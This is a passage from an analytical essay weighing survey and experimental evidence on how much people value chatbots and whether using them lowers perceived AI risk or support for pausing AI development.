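The researchers' figures imply that a small share of users accounts for much of the total value. Half of all users value the tools at $11.48 a month or less, so together they account for at most about $8 billion of the $172 billion, or 5%. The 12% who refused $500 contribute at least $60 (12% of $500) to the mean of $124.50, or nearly half. Their real share is probably larger, since some of them might have refused $1,000.

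Campaigners facing a vote on taking chatbots away would find these numbers much less frightening than the $172 billion figure. By the survey's adoption figure, 44% of adults aged 18 to 64 do not use generative AI. Another 28% use it but would give it up for a month for about the price of a sandwich, while about 7% would turn down $500 to give it up for that long.

But 7% of that age group is around 14 million people. Politicians often hear more from a few people with a lot to lose than from a majority with little to lose, because people facing a large loss have a reason to write letters, give money and change their vote over one issue. AI companies could also recruit allies from this group. So the second premise holds, but the resistance would come mainly from a committed minority, while most users would be fairly indifferent.

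Frequent use is the best predictor of who belongs to that minority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that regular users' median valuation is about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', after allowing for other differences. The median is also about $9 higher for men and for people who use AI at work, and about $19 higher for Asian users than for white users. People who use the tools to look things up or for technical help such as coding also value them more.

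Older users value the tools more than younger ones, even though adults under 50 are twice as likely to use ChatGPT. Perhaps older people who use a chatbot have usually found a particular use for it. A college degree makes no detectable difference, and income makes little. Which chatbot people use doesn't matter much either. Egan and colleagues likewise find that consumers treat the services as close substitutes, and that between 20% and 45% of a provider's paying customers are still with it a year later. The large valuations are for AI tools as a whole, and most users would lose very little if one chatbot disappeared, as long as they could switch to another.

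### How chatbots compare with other products

The median user values AI about as much as people have valued Wikipedia. Slides by Brynjolfsson (2025) give a median willingness to accept for Wikipedia of $150 a year, or $12.50 a month. *GDP-B* (Nguyen, 2025) reports $37 a month for Facebook in 2017, roughly three times the March 2026 chatbot median even before adjusting for inflation.

Nguyen's surveys put the monthly surplus at $1,245 from a smartphone and $506 from a computer, compared with a mean of $124.50 from AI. The $500 cap lowers the AI figure, so the true gap is probably smaller. The comparison still makes sense, because people without a chatbot can use a search engine or ask a colleague, but losing a phone means losing maps, messages and the chatbot too.

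AI is catching up, however. A small survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median valuation of only 52 cents. Ordinary users would not have missed chatbots then, but that was noticeably less true fifteen months later.

### How far to trust the figures

The offers were hypothetical. Nobody received $500 or lost access to anything, so people gave up nothing by refusing, and some who refused might have taken real money. Researchers have dealt with this problem for other products. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which Facebook users bid for the payment they would need to stop using it, with real money at stake. The winner's payment depended on somebody else's bid, so people had no reason to exaggerate. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2018) checked the yes-or-no survey method against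 experiments that required people to give up Facebook. They and their co-authors on the AI survey list the same check for AI as future work.

The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but 25.5% of respondents had a paid AI subscription. Egan and colleagues' card data put the share at 2.9% of consumers, which would be only about 5% of users. Part of the difference arises because the survey counted subscriptions paid for by an employer and the card data did not. Even so, the panel probably contains too many enthusiasts, which would push the mean up.

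Other features of the survey push the estimate down, including the $500 cap and a user count that leaves out everyone over 64. A month is also short enough for people to put off some tasks and manage others with difficulty, so they might want more than twelve times the monthly amount to go without chatbots for a year.

The paper also gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table and $2.27 in parts of the text. Nobody saw an offer between $1 and $10, so both figures depend on how the researchers drew the curve across that gap. Either way, the median user wanted only a few dollars. The choice affects how fast the median seems to have grown, since $11.48 is about five times $2.27 but only about three and a half times $3.39.

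The study counts only what users gain. It leaves out harm to other people, including the catastrophes that AI campaigners fear, and harms that users may not notice, such as losing a skill. Its total of $172 billion therefore cannot show whether restraint would be worthwhile. The study also assumes that each person gives up AI while everyone else keeps it, but some users might prefer that nobody had it.

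### What happened when people started or stopped

Browsing records provide a check on survey answers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because families who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, the researchers looked at what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent much of their time on sites for tasks a chatbot could later do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and the researchers used that difference to estimate the effect of adoption.

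People who adopted ChatGPT spent about as long as before on productive online tasks such as studying, job hunting and research, but much more time on leisure sites. The researchers think ChatGPT let people finish their tasks faster and enjoy the time they saved. Their model implies that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. That range is uncertain because the records show how long people spent on a site but not what they got done there, and they leave out phones. The estimated rise in leisure browsing, to more than four times its earlier level, also looks too large for a typical household.

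An experiment that took AI away from users makes the benefit look less certain. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, yet the two-week group did not report working significantly longer hours. They may have got less done in those hours, but the experiment did not measure that.

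They became slightly less lonely than the other group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people face to face. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues what they would normally have asked a chatbot. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

The experiment left out people who would have refused to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. Those users account for most of the value in the survey, and two weeks without AI might have been much worse for them. The results suggest that other users may overestimate how much they would miss it. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the group that had gone without AI for longer still reported using it less than the other group, although usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference.

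## How a perceived benefit lowers perceived risk

The argument's third premise is that people who value a technology are less willing to see it restrained. One reason could be that they don't want to lose it. Psychologists have suggested that liking a technology also makes it look less dangerous. If that is true of AI, the people with the most to lose from a pause would also be the hardest for campaigners to convince that one is needed.

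### What people's behaviour suggests about acceptable risk

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk a society accepts by looking at the risks it already runs. This approach, called revealed preference, treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with estimates of what those activities were worth in money. He suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk grows with roughly the third power of the benefit:

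acceptable risk ∝ (benefit)³

Under this rule, if a technology becomes twice as useful, people will put up with eight times the danger.

The two findings have opposite implications for AI. The benefits of chatbots would make people more tolerant of risk. But people accept the risk of a wrong answer when they choose to use a chatbot, and they don't choose the risk that a laboratory will lose control of a powerful model, just as nobody chose to live within range of a missile. By Starr's reasoning, people should tolerate much less of the danger that AI campaigners warn about.

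Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and got different results. Part of the evidence for Starr's third-power relationship came from miners, who earned more where accident rates were higher. Starr had counted their whole wage as payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the ordinary work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay.

Refitting Starr's data gave a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. His line for involuntary risks used only four points, and one of those, natural hazards, had no benefit figure. Without that point, the power was about six. The two refitted lines also crossed, so there was no constant ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, while another defensible method gave about $100.

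Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people act on how dangerous they think it is. Starr noticed that more people took up driving as it became safer. Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes had risen about fourfold while the share of people travelling by car rose about sevenfold, which means many new drivers may have started because they could now afford a car. They still thought the benefits people see in an activity were clearly related to the risks they accept.

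### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough*, instead asked people directly, surveying 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Respondents gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Respondents scored benefits the same way. They also said how much safer each item would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be just acceptable. They then rated each risk on nine characteristics, including how new it was, how much control people had over it and how much they dreaded it.

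Respondents rated nuclear power and motor vehicles as the two riskiest items, but thought cars were far more beneficial. In this survey and later ones using the same list, nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on almost every characteristic. People saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Cars killed far more people, but in a familiar way and usually a few at a time.

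This survey found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, although later papers often cite it as evidence that people see less risk where they see more benefit. A relationship appeared only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level respondents would accept, and it was positive, meaning that people would accept more danger from more useful things.

Psychologists later made a different claim, that liking a product makes it look safer. This matters for a campaign because people who accept more risk in return for more benefit can still change their minds when they learn that the risk is larger than they thought, while those who think a product is safe because they like it may never take the evidence of danger seriously.

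### The affect heuristic

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic examined why people tend to see less risk in activities and technologies they consider more useful. They found that the pattern depended on a person's overall opinion of the activity or technology. People who liked it rated its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

In reality, riskier activities probably tend to be more beneficial. A very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but a useless and dangerous one is unlikely to survive, because society would ban it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, offer this as a hypothesis rather than a measurement, and cigarettes are an exception. If the hypothesis is broadly right, people have the relationship backwards when they judge more beneficial activities to be less risky.

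Their explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by whether they feel good or bad about it. A person asked how risky nuclear power is answers from a general feeling about it, and uses the same feeling to judge its benefits.

A rival explanation was that people might weigh risks against benefits carefully, then report the balance whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Someone who thinks X-rays are somewhat dangerous but extremely useful might call them low in risk, meaning the risk is worth taking. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that careful weighing takes time and feelings come quickly, so hurrying people should weaken the inverse relationship if they are weighing and strengthen it if they are relying on feeling.

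They tested this on 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia. The students rated 23 items on seven-point scales, once for risk to Australian society and once for benefit. A computer assigned 28 students to a version with a 5.2-second time limit, after which a warning flashed and the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

For each item, the researchers then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more benefit a student saw, the less risk they saw, without exception, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. These are some of the results:

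| Item | With time limit | Without time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic beverages | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Cars | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Cellular phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Microwave ovens | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The relationship was more strongly negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, as the affect heuristic predicts. But with so few students in each group, chance alone could easily move the correlation for a single item by 0.2. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each student across 21 items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, whose ratings were extreme. These correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference is about 0.45 standard deviations by my calculation, and the researchers reported that it only "approached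 significance".

Without the time limit, only cars and cellular phones, both products that people use every day, had a statistically significant inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. This is weak evidence that everyday use matters, because testing 23 items at the 5% level should produce about one such result by chance. Microwave ovens and bicycles, which are just as ordinary, had no significant inverse relationship.

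The second experiment matters more for AI because it tested whether information about a technology's benefits changes how people judge its risks, and vice versa. Participants read information designed to make a technology's benefits or risks look higher or lower. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, the archive record of the data, lists the three technologies as nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Information about benefits changed judgments of risk even though it contained nothing about danger, and information about risks changed judgments of benefit.

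The affect heuristic predicted this result, but so does the rival explanation, that people asked about risk report the balance of risk and benefit. Good news about the benefit would then also lower the "risk" they report. So the case that feelings are responsible depends heavily on the small time-pressure experiment. The difference matters to campaigners because, if people are only reporting a balance, a chatbot user who calls AI low in risk may still know that it is dangerous.

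Efendić and colleagues (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, repeated the information experiment in two larger studies. They found the inverse relationship again, except that telling people a technology had low benefits did not make them think it was riskier. If this carries over to AI, campaigners would gain little by telling people that chatbots are overrated, but companies could make AI look safer just by advertising what it does well.

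A perceived benefit can lower perceived risk even if it doesn't come from a household product. Pride in a country's bomb, or gratitude for the peace it supposedly kept, could also have made nuclear weapons look less dangerous. But chatbot users experience many small benefits themselves, whereas supporters of deterrence had to rely largely on what their governments told them.

### What people say about AI

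The inverse relationship also appears in judgments of AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do or cause within ten years, such as making medical diagnoses, creating jobs or deciding how wars are fought. Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, usefulness and whether they would be positive or negative overall.

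On a scale from −100 to +100, respondents on average rated AI's risk at about +35, its usefulness at −5 and its overall value at −20. Although they viewed AI unfavorably on average, those who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the same respondents with 119 academic AI experts. It used a regression to estimate how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit each predicted overall value when the other stayed the same. The weights below are in standard deviations, so a weight of 0.70 for benefit means that one standard deviation more perceived benefit goes with 0.70 standard deviations more overall value.

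| | German public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of perceived benefit | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Weight of perceived risk | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |

Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. The experts also separated risk from benefit more than the public did, which might mean people rely less on a general feeling when they know a subject well. But the researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and public email lists, and people who work on AI have their own reasons to think well of it.

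I would not read much into the larger weight for benefit. Rating something "useful" is very close to rating it "positive", so the two answers would match closely whatever people thought about risk. Each rating also came from a single question. In *Measuring risk/benefit perceptions of emerging technologies*, Binder, Cacciatore and colleagues (2011) compared ways of measuring opinions about nanotechnology and biofuels, and warned that single questions can mislead researchers about what shapes those opinions.

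*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a larger survey, conducted in January 2026, of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Four questions covered AI's benefits to society and four covered its risks, so respondents could rate both as high. They also said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

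People who saw more benefits in AI were much more supportive of its military use, with a weight of 0.63. People who saw more risks were also slightly more supportive, with a weight of 0.13, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would be less supportive. This held even for the fully autonomous system, the least popular use in every country.

One explanation the researchers offer is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own country to have it before an enemy does. Similarly, fear of fallout mostly did not turn Americans against bomb tests in the 1950s.

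Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with almost any statement, and so score high on benefits, risks and military uses alike. That would help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were keener on military AI, another result that contradicted the predictions. But it cannot fully explain the results, because people who agreed that autonomous weapons are immoral were less supportive of the fully autonomous system. Whatever the explanation, worrying about AI did not make people oppose its use by their armed forces.

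Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion on its military use more than fear of killer robots does. That would support the argument about consumer benefits, but their questions about benefits concerned economic growth, government planning, political parties and threats to humanity, not whether chatbots had saved respondents time.

### From a judgment to a vote

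This mechanism protects AI from restraint only if a person who finds a chatbot helpful comes to feel better about AI in general, therefore sees less danger in it, and so becomes less willing to support a pause. The experiments bear on the middle step, from better feelings to lower perceived danger. It is much less certain that a helpful chatbot improves people's feelings about AI in general, or that seeing less danger reduces their support for a pause.

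An effect also weakens when it passes through an intermediate step. Suppose that the correlation of −0.64 in the German survey were entirely due to perceived benefit lowering perceived risk, and that perceived risk had a correlation of 0.3 with support for a pause, a figure chosen only for illustration. If perceived benefit affected support in no other way, its correlation with support would be −0.64 × 0.3, or about −0.19. It would then explain less than 4% of the variation in support. That could decide a close referendum, but many people who value AI would still want it paused.

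At the start of the chain, the studies ask about the wrong pair of things. The premise is about people who get a direct benefit from a product that may endanger everyone, and none of the three main studies compares those two:

| Study | Benefit to whom | Risk to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Finucane and colleagues | Australian society | Australian society |
| Brauner and colleagues | Not specified | The respondent |
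| Jungherr and colleagues | The economy, government, parties, humanity | Workers, voters, humanity |

A person can consistently find a chatbot useful for job applications and think that the next generation of models could be catastrophic, just as plenty of people enjoy driving and worry about climate change. Polls on slowing AI show that many Americans both use AI and worry about it.

Brauner and colleagues asked about harm to society as well as risk to the respondent, but they dropped the question about society because the answers were so similar, with a correlation of 0.93. This similarity may not mean that people hardly separate the two, because many of the 71 statements described things that would threaten individuals and society together, such as AI deciding about our death. A better test would be to ask about a chatbot that helps its user today while its maker trains something more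 dangerous, but the survey did not include such a case.

What people mean when they call AI risky also matters. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, criticise general risk ratings because they don't reveal the fears behind them. A person who calls AI in the courts risky may be thinking of mistakes, of bias or of a judge without empathy. Months of good answers from a chatbot might well calm a fear of mistakes. They are weaker evidence that developers can control a much stronger model, but the affect heuristic implies that some users will feel reassured about that too.

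On the last step, Kieslich and colleagues cite studies in which people who saw more risk in AI also preferred stronger regulation. This fits the premise, but people can want stronger regulation and still oppose a pause, and risk is not the only influence on their views of regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, which asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Support depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, about right or too weak. Asking about the planned rules is close to asking about support for regulation again, but the influence of politics suggests that many people take their view of regulation from their party as much as from their view of the technology.

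Some objections to a technology have little to do with risk. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) argues that surveys in the tradition of Fischhoff and colleagues omit important reasons why people reject technologies, including the belief that a technology tampers with nature. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to build a mind greater than our own would not be reassured by a helpful chatbot.

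Hardly any of this research can establish cause and effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while about 12% used survey experiments. Survey respondents who find AI useful may see less danger because of the benefit, or they may have started using AI because they never thought it dangerous. If the second explanation is mostly right, the spread of chatbots would weaken support for a pause much less than the correlations suggest.

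## Using AI while wanting it slowed or gone

About half of American adults use chatbots, and nearly two thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, so many users must hold that view. Using AI doesn't stop people from wanting it slowed, but it may make them less keen on the idea. Researchers have to compare users with non-users to find out whether it does.

### Polls on the pace of AI

In a February 2026 survey for Pew, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The rest were unsure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 2,140 adults that September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

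The Pew figures set a minimum for how many users want AI to slow down. Non-users were 51% of adults, so even if all of them said AI was advancing too quickly, users who agreed must have made up another 12% of adults, or about a quarter of all users. The true share is probably much higher, since non-users are unlikely to be unanimous. Only 2% of all adults wanted faster progress, so at most 4% of users can have wanted it.

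People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes a September poll as showing that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. That position is closer to Amodei's proposal than to PauseAI's open-ended halt.

Some pollsters have asked about stronger measures, but in wording that made agreement easy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, found that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That wording made saying no seem like accepting unsafe AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is an attractive word too,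 but few voters chose speed even though the question gave a national security reason for it.

None of these questions mentioned what people might lose. A chatbot user who supports a pause in a poll may not have considered that it could mean years without a better chatbot, so the results measure opinion before people have heard arguments about what they would give up.

### More use and less enthusiasm

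Americans have become gloomier about AI while using it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares polls from April 2025 and March 2026:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
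| Think the government does too little to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

This does not show that using AI makes people dislike it. Other things changed during that year, including expectations about jobs, and opinion might have soured even more if fewer people had found AI useful. Attitudes have also improved while use was growing. According to Gallup (2026), trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years before it fell from 31% to 27% this year.

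Age differences are just as easy to misread. Young adults are among the keenest users of chatbots, but 48% of those under 30 told Pew that AI would have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Even so, users could be more favourable than non-users at every age. The invented figures below show how:

| Invented example | Share who use AI | Users who are negative | Non-users who are negative | Whole group negative |
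|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 70% | 45% | 60% | 49.5% |
| Older adults | 30% | 20% | 45% | 37.5% |

In this example, users are less negative than non-users in both age groups, yet the younger group, which has more users, is more negative overall. Younger people might be more negative for reasons unrelated to their own use, such as a shortage of entry-level jobs.

Young people are the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society, but they may not be the most eager to slow it. In a poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group, while younger adults were more divided.

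### Comparing users with non-users

The best comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. It groups respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month: never, up to a few times, or many times to almost every day.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US negatively | 54% | 40% | 29% |
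| Expect AI to affect jobs negatively | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect AI to affect privacy negatively | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country, but just as likely to expect it to harm jobs and privacy. If liking AI made all its dangers look smaller, as the affect heuristic suggests, heavy users should have been less worried about jobs and privacy too. They differed from non-users in seeing more benefits. In education, for example, 44% of heavy users expected a positive effect, compared with 14% of non-users.

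The groups hardly differed on policy. Heavy users were 8 points less likely than non-users to want more regulation, but the sample included only 253 non-users, so the margin of error on that gap is about 9 points. Age may also explain some of the gap, because people between 30 and 49 used AI the most and were the age group least likely to say the government had done too little.

Party mattered far more for policy. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to want more regulation and 15 points more likely to oppose a local data centre, though the parties differed by only 5 points on whether AI would be bad for the country. People's hopes for AI seem to depend on their experience of it, but their politics seems to shape what they want the government to do.

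Opposition to local data centres also rose between the spring and summer surveys, from 49% to 61%. It grew by 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users. But opposition to data centres is an imperfect measure of support for restraining AI. Most opponents in the Quinnipiac poll cited electricity costs or water use, and people can object to a nearby data centre while still wanting the service it provides.

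People who dislike AI are less likely to start using it, so the small differences on regulation and data centres may be larger than the effect of using it. But Annenberg did not ask about a pause, and heavy users might resist a pause more than they resist regulation.

One survey gives some reason to expect that people closer to AI will be more opposed to banning it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about a more unusual kind of AI, systems that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. Among the researchers, 66% disagreed, but they have careers in AI to protect, which ordinary chatbot users do not.

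Familiarity can also make people more worried. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The people who reported knowing the most were also the most likely to be very excited.

### The product market trap

Someone can also use a product every day and demand money to give it up, yet prefer that it did not exist for anyone, a situation economists call a product market trap.

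Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for one among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked each student three things about a four-week break:

1. How much would you need to be paid to switch off your own account while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university had also been asked to switch off, in return for payment?
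3. Would you rather have the accounts of all participating students switched off, including yours, or leave things as they are? How much would you pay, or need to be paid, for the switch-off?

TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform by themselves, and $39 to leave when others had been asked to leave too. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone taking part.

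The answers look contradictory only if being without TikTok is the same experience in both cases. For a student who quits alone, friends go on sharing videos and jokes that the student misses. If everyone quits, there is much less to miss. Counting a campus without TikTok as zero, the average answers imply these values for four weeks:

| Situation | Value to the average user |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
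| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 |
| Everyone else uses it, but the student does not | −$79 |

A student deciding alone can only keep using TikTok or be left out while others use it. Using it is $55 better, so it is rational for the student to keep it and ask for $55 to stop. If the student could decide for the whole campus, it would also be rational to pay up to $24 for nobody to use TikTok, because that is $24 better than the present situation.

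Economists normally measure consumer surplus by the $55, and by that measure TikTok makes its users better off. The calculation leaves out the harm that TikTok does to people who don't use it. In the researchers' notation, if u(1, X) is the value of using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is the value of not using it, then:

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

surplus from the product's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

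A user of a free product is in a trap when the first quantity is positive and the second is negative. This can happen only if other people's use makes non-users worse off, meaning u(0, X) is lower than u(0, 0).

Only about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for the mass switch-off. When the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, users on average wanted a substantial payment to accept one. That makes it unlikely that students were just expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or that the method would show a trap for any product.

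The $24 is less reliable than the $55. The researchers said they would carry out the mass switch-off only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of reaching that target at about 45% on average, so they took the possibility seriously. But 43% of TikTok users declined to take part in the study, and they may have been more attached to the app. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may have wanted a four-week break from TikTok rather than its permanent disappearance.

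The $39 answer suggests that campaigners would find a voluntary pledge hard to sustain. The average user would still have wanted to stay even after many others had agreed to leave. Somebody would have to enforce a collective exit, and even a law can fail if too few people obey it. About one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with their country's social media ban, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

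If chatbots work the same way, the large sums some users want for giving them up are poor evidence that they oppose restricting AI. A person might refuse $500 to stop using AI while everyone else continued, and still vote to restrict it for everyone.

### Whether chatbots are a trap

Many uses of chatbots don't fit this pattern. Someone who asks why the dishwasher is leaking gets the same help whether or not the neighbours use AI. Searches like this are the most common use, and for them a chatbot is more like a map app than like TikTok.

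Competition is different. If only one job applicant polishes a cover letter with AI, that person gains an advantage. If all the applicants do it, the letters improve but there is still only one job, and anyone who wrote without AI would fall behind. A student whose classmates use AI for homework is in a similar position.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this pressure among parents of teenagers. In the main experiment, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One participant in a hundred had a real chance of getting the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on their answer, which gave parents a reason to be truthful. The amount they would pay rose by more than 60%, or about $11, from the 20% scenario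 to the 80% scenario.

Yet 44% of the parents said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. The figure was 57% among parents who had read about an experiment in which students who used AI freely did worse on later tests. Reading about the experiment made parents more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning but barely changed what they would pay. When researchers asked parents why they let their child use AI despite wanting a ban, the most common answer, given by about 20%, was concern about falling behind.

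This is the closest anyone has come to finding an AI trap, though it is not quite proof. Parents put a price on their own child's subscription, but they answered only yes or no about a ban, and their answers had no consequences. They also saw all four scenarios together, which may have encouraged them to name a higher price for each. And a parent who wants AI out of schools may be glad to have it at work. Another survey, the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1*, found that 75% of American parents supported pausing the introduction of AI into schools, but it doesn't show what they think of AI elsewhere either.

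In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, and another 22% were undecided. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% would get rid of it and 27% would not.

The 42% includes people who never use AI, so it does not show how many users feel trapped. In a separate survey in December 2025, YouGov found that 37% of British adults never used AI. If all of them wanted it gone, the other 5% of adults who did would be users, or about one user in twelve. If none of them did, about two thirds of users would want it gone. YouGov would need to publish users' and non-users' answers separately to narrow that range.

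In another British survey, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 48% of people said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 43% said they would use AI in future. These could be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%, so the results don't show that people are using AI against their will. Among university students, 43% thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 24% of the general public. That is hard to reconcile with YouGov's result for young adults, although many people aged 18 to 24 are not students.

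King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of British adults deliberately limit how much they use AI. Members of Generation Z use it more regularly than millennials or baby boomers, but are also more likely to limit their use. The main reasons people gave for limiting it were privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working as they already do (22%). Neither reason suggests a trap in which people keep using AI because others do, since people who can cut back on their own don't need everyone else to stop. The survey also found that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. This is better evidence of a trap, but they were thinking of exposure to AI, which could include a bank's automated helpline as well as pressure to use a chatbot.

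### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test for the trap directly by asking the same chatbot users two questions. The first, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already asked, is how much they would need to be paid to give up AI on their own for a month. The second is how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone in their school, workplace or country to give it up too. Researchers would have to separate competitive uses from private ones, because the same person might want AI gone from job applications but still want to use it for cooking.

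Even that would not show how users feel about a pause that left existing chatbots running. Researchers would also have to describe a specific halt to stronger models in the survey, including what would happen to the tools people already have, and ask respondents whether they support it.

To find out whether using AI changes people's views on the pause, researchers would need to randomly assign who uses it. They could give some non-users free access and training, or pay some regular users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did, and ask everyone about the pause a few months later. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 55% to 50% would require about 1,600 people in each group. With Zhao and colleagues' 625 participants split evenly into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

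### How strongly people hold these views

People's desire to slow AI matters less in politics if they rarely think about it. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that in May 2026 nearly eight in ten American voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But people can call any number of problems urgent when pollsters ask about them one at a time. When the ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office, asked people to pick the important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living, the National Health Service and the economy. The share choosing employment rose from 31% to 54% in two years. Worry about AI may explain some of that increase, but a government could respond by helping jobseekers without restricting AI development.

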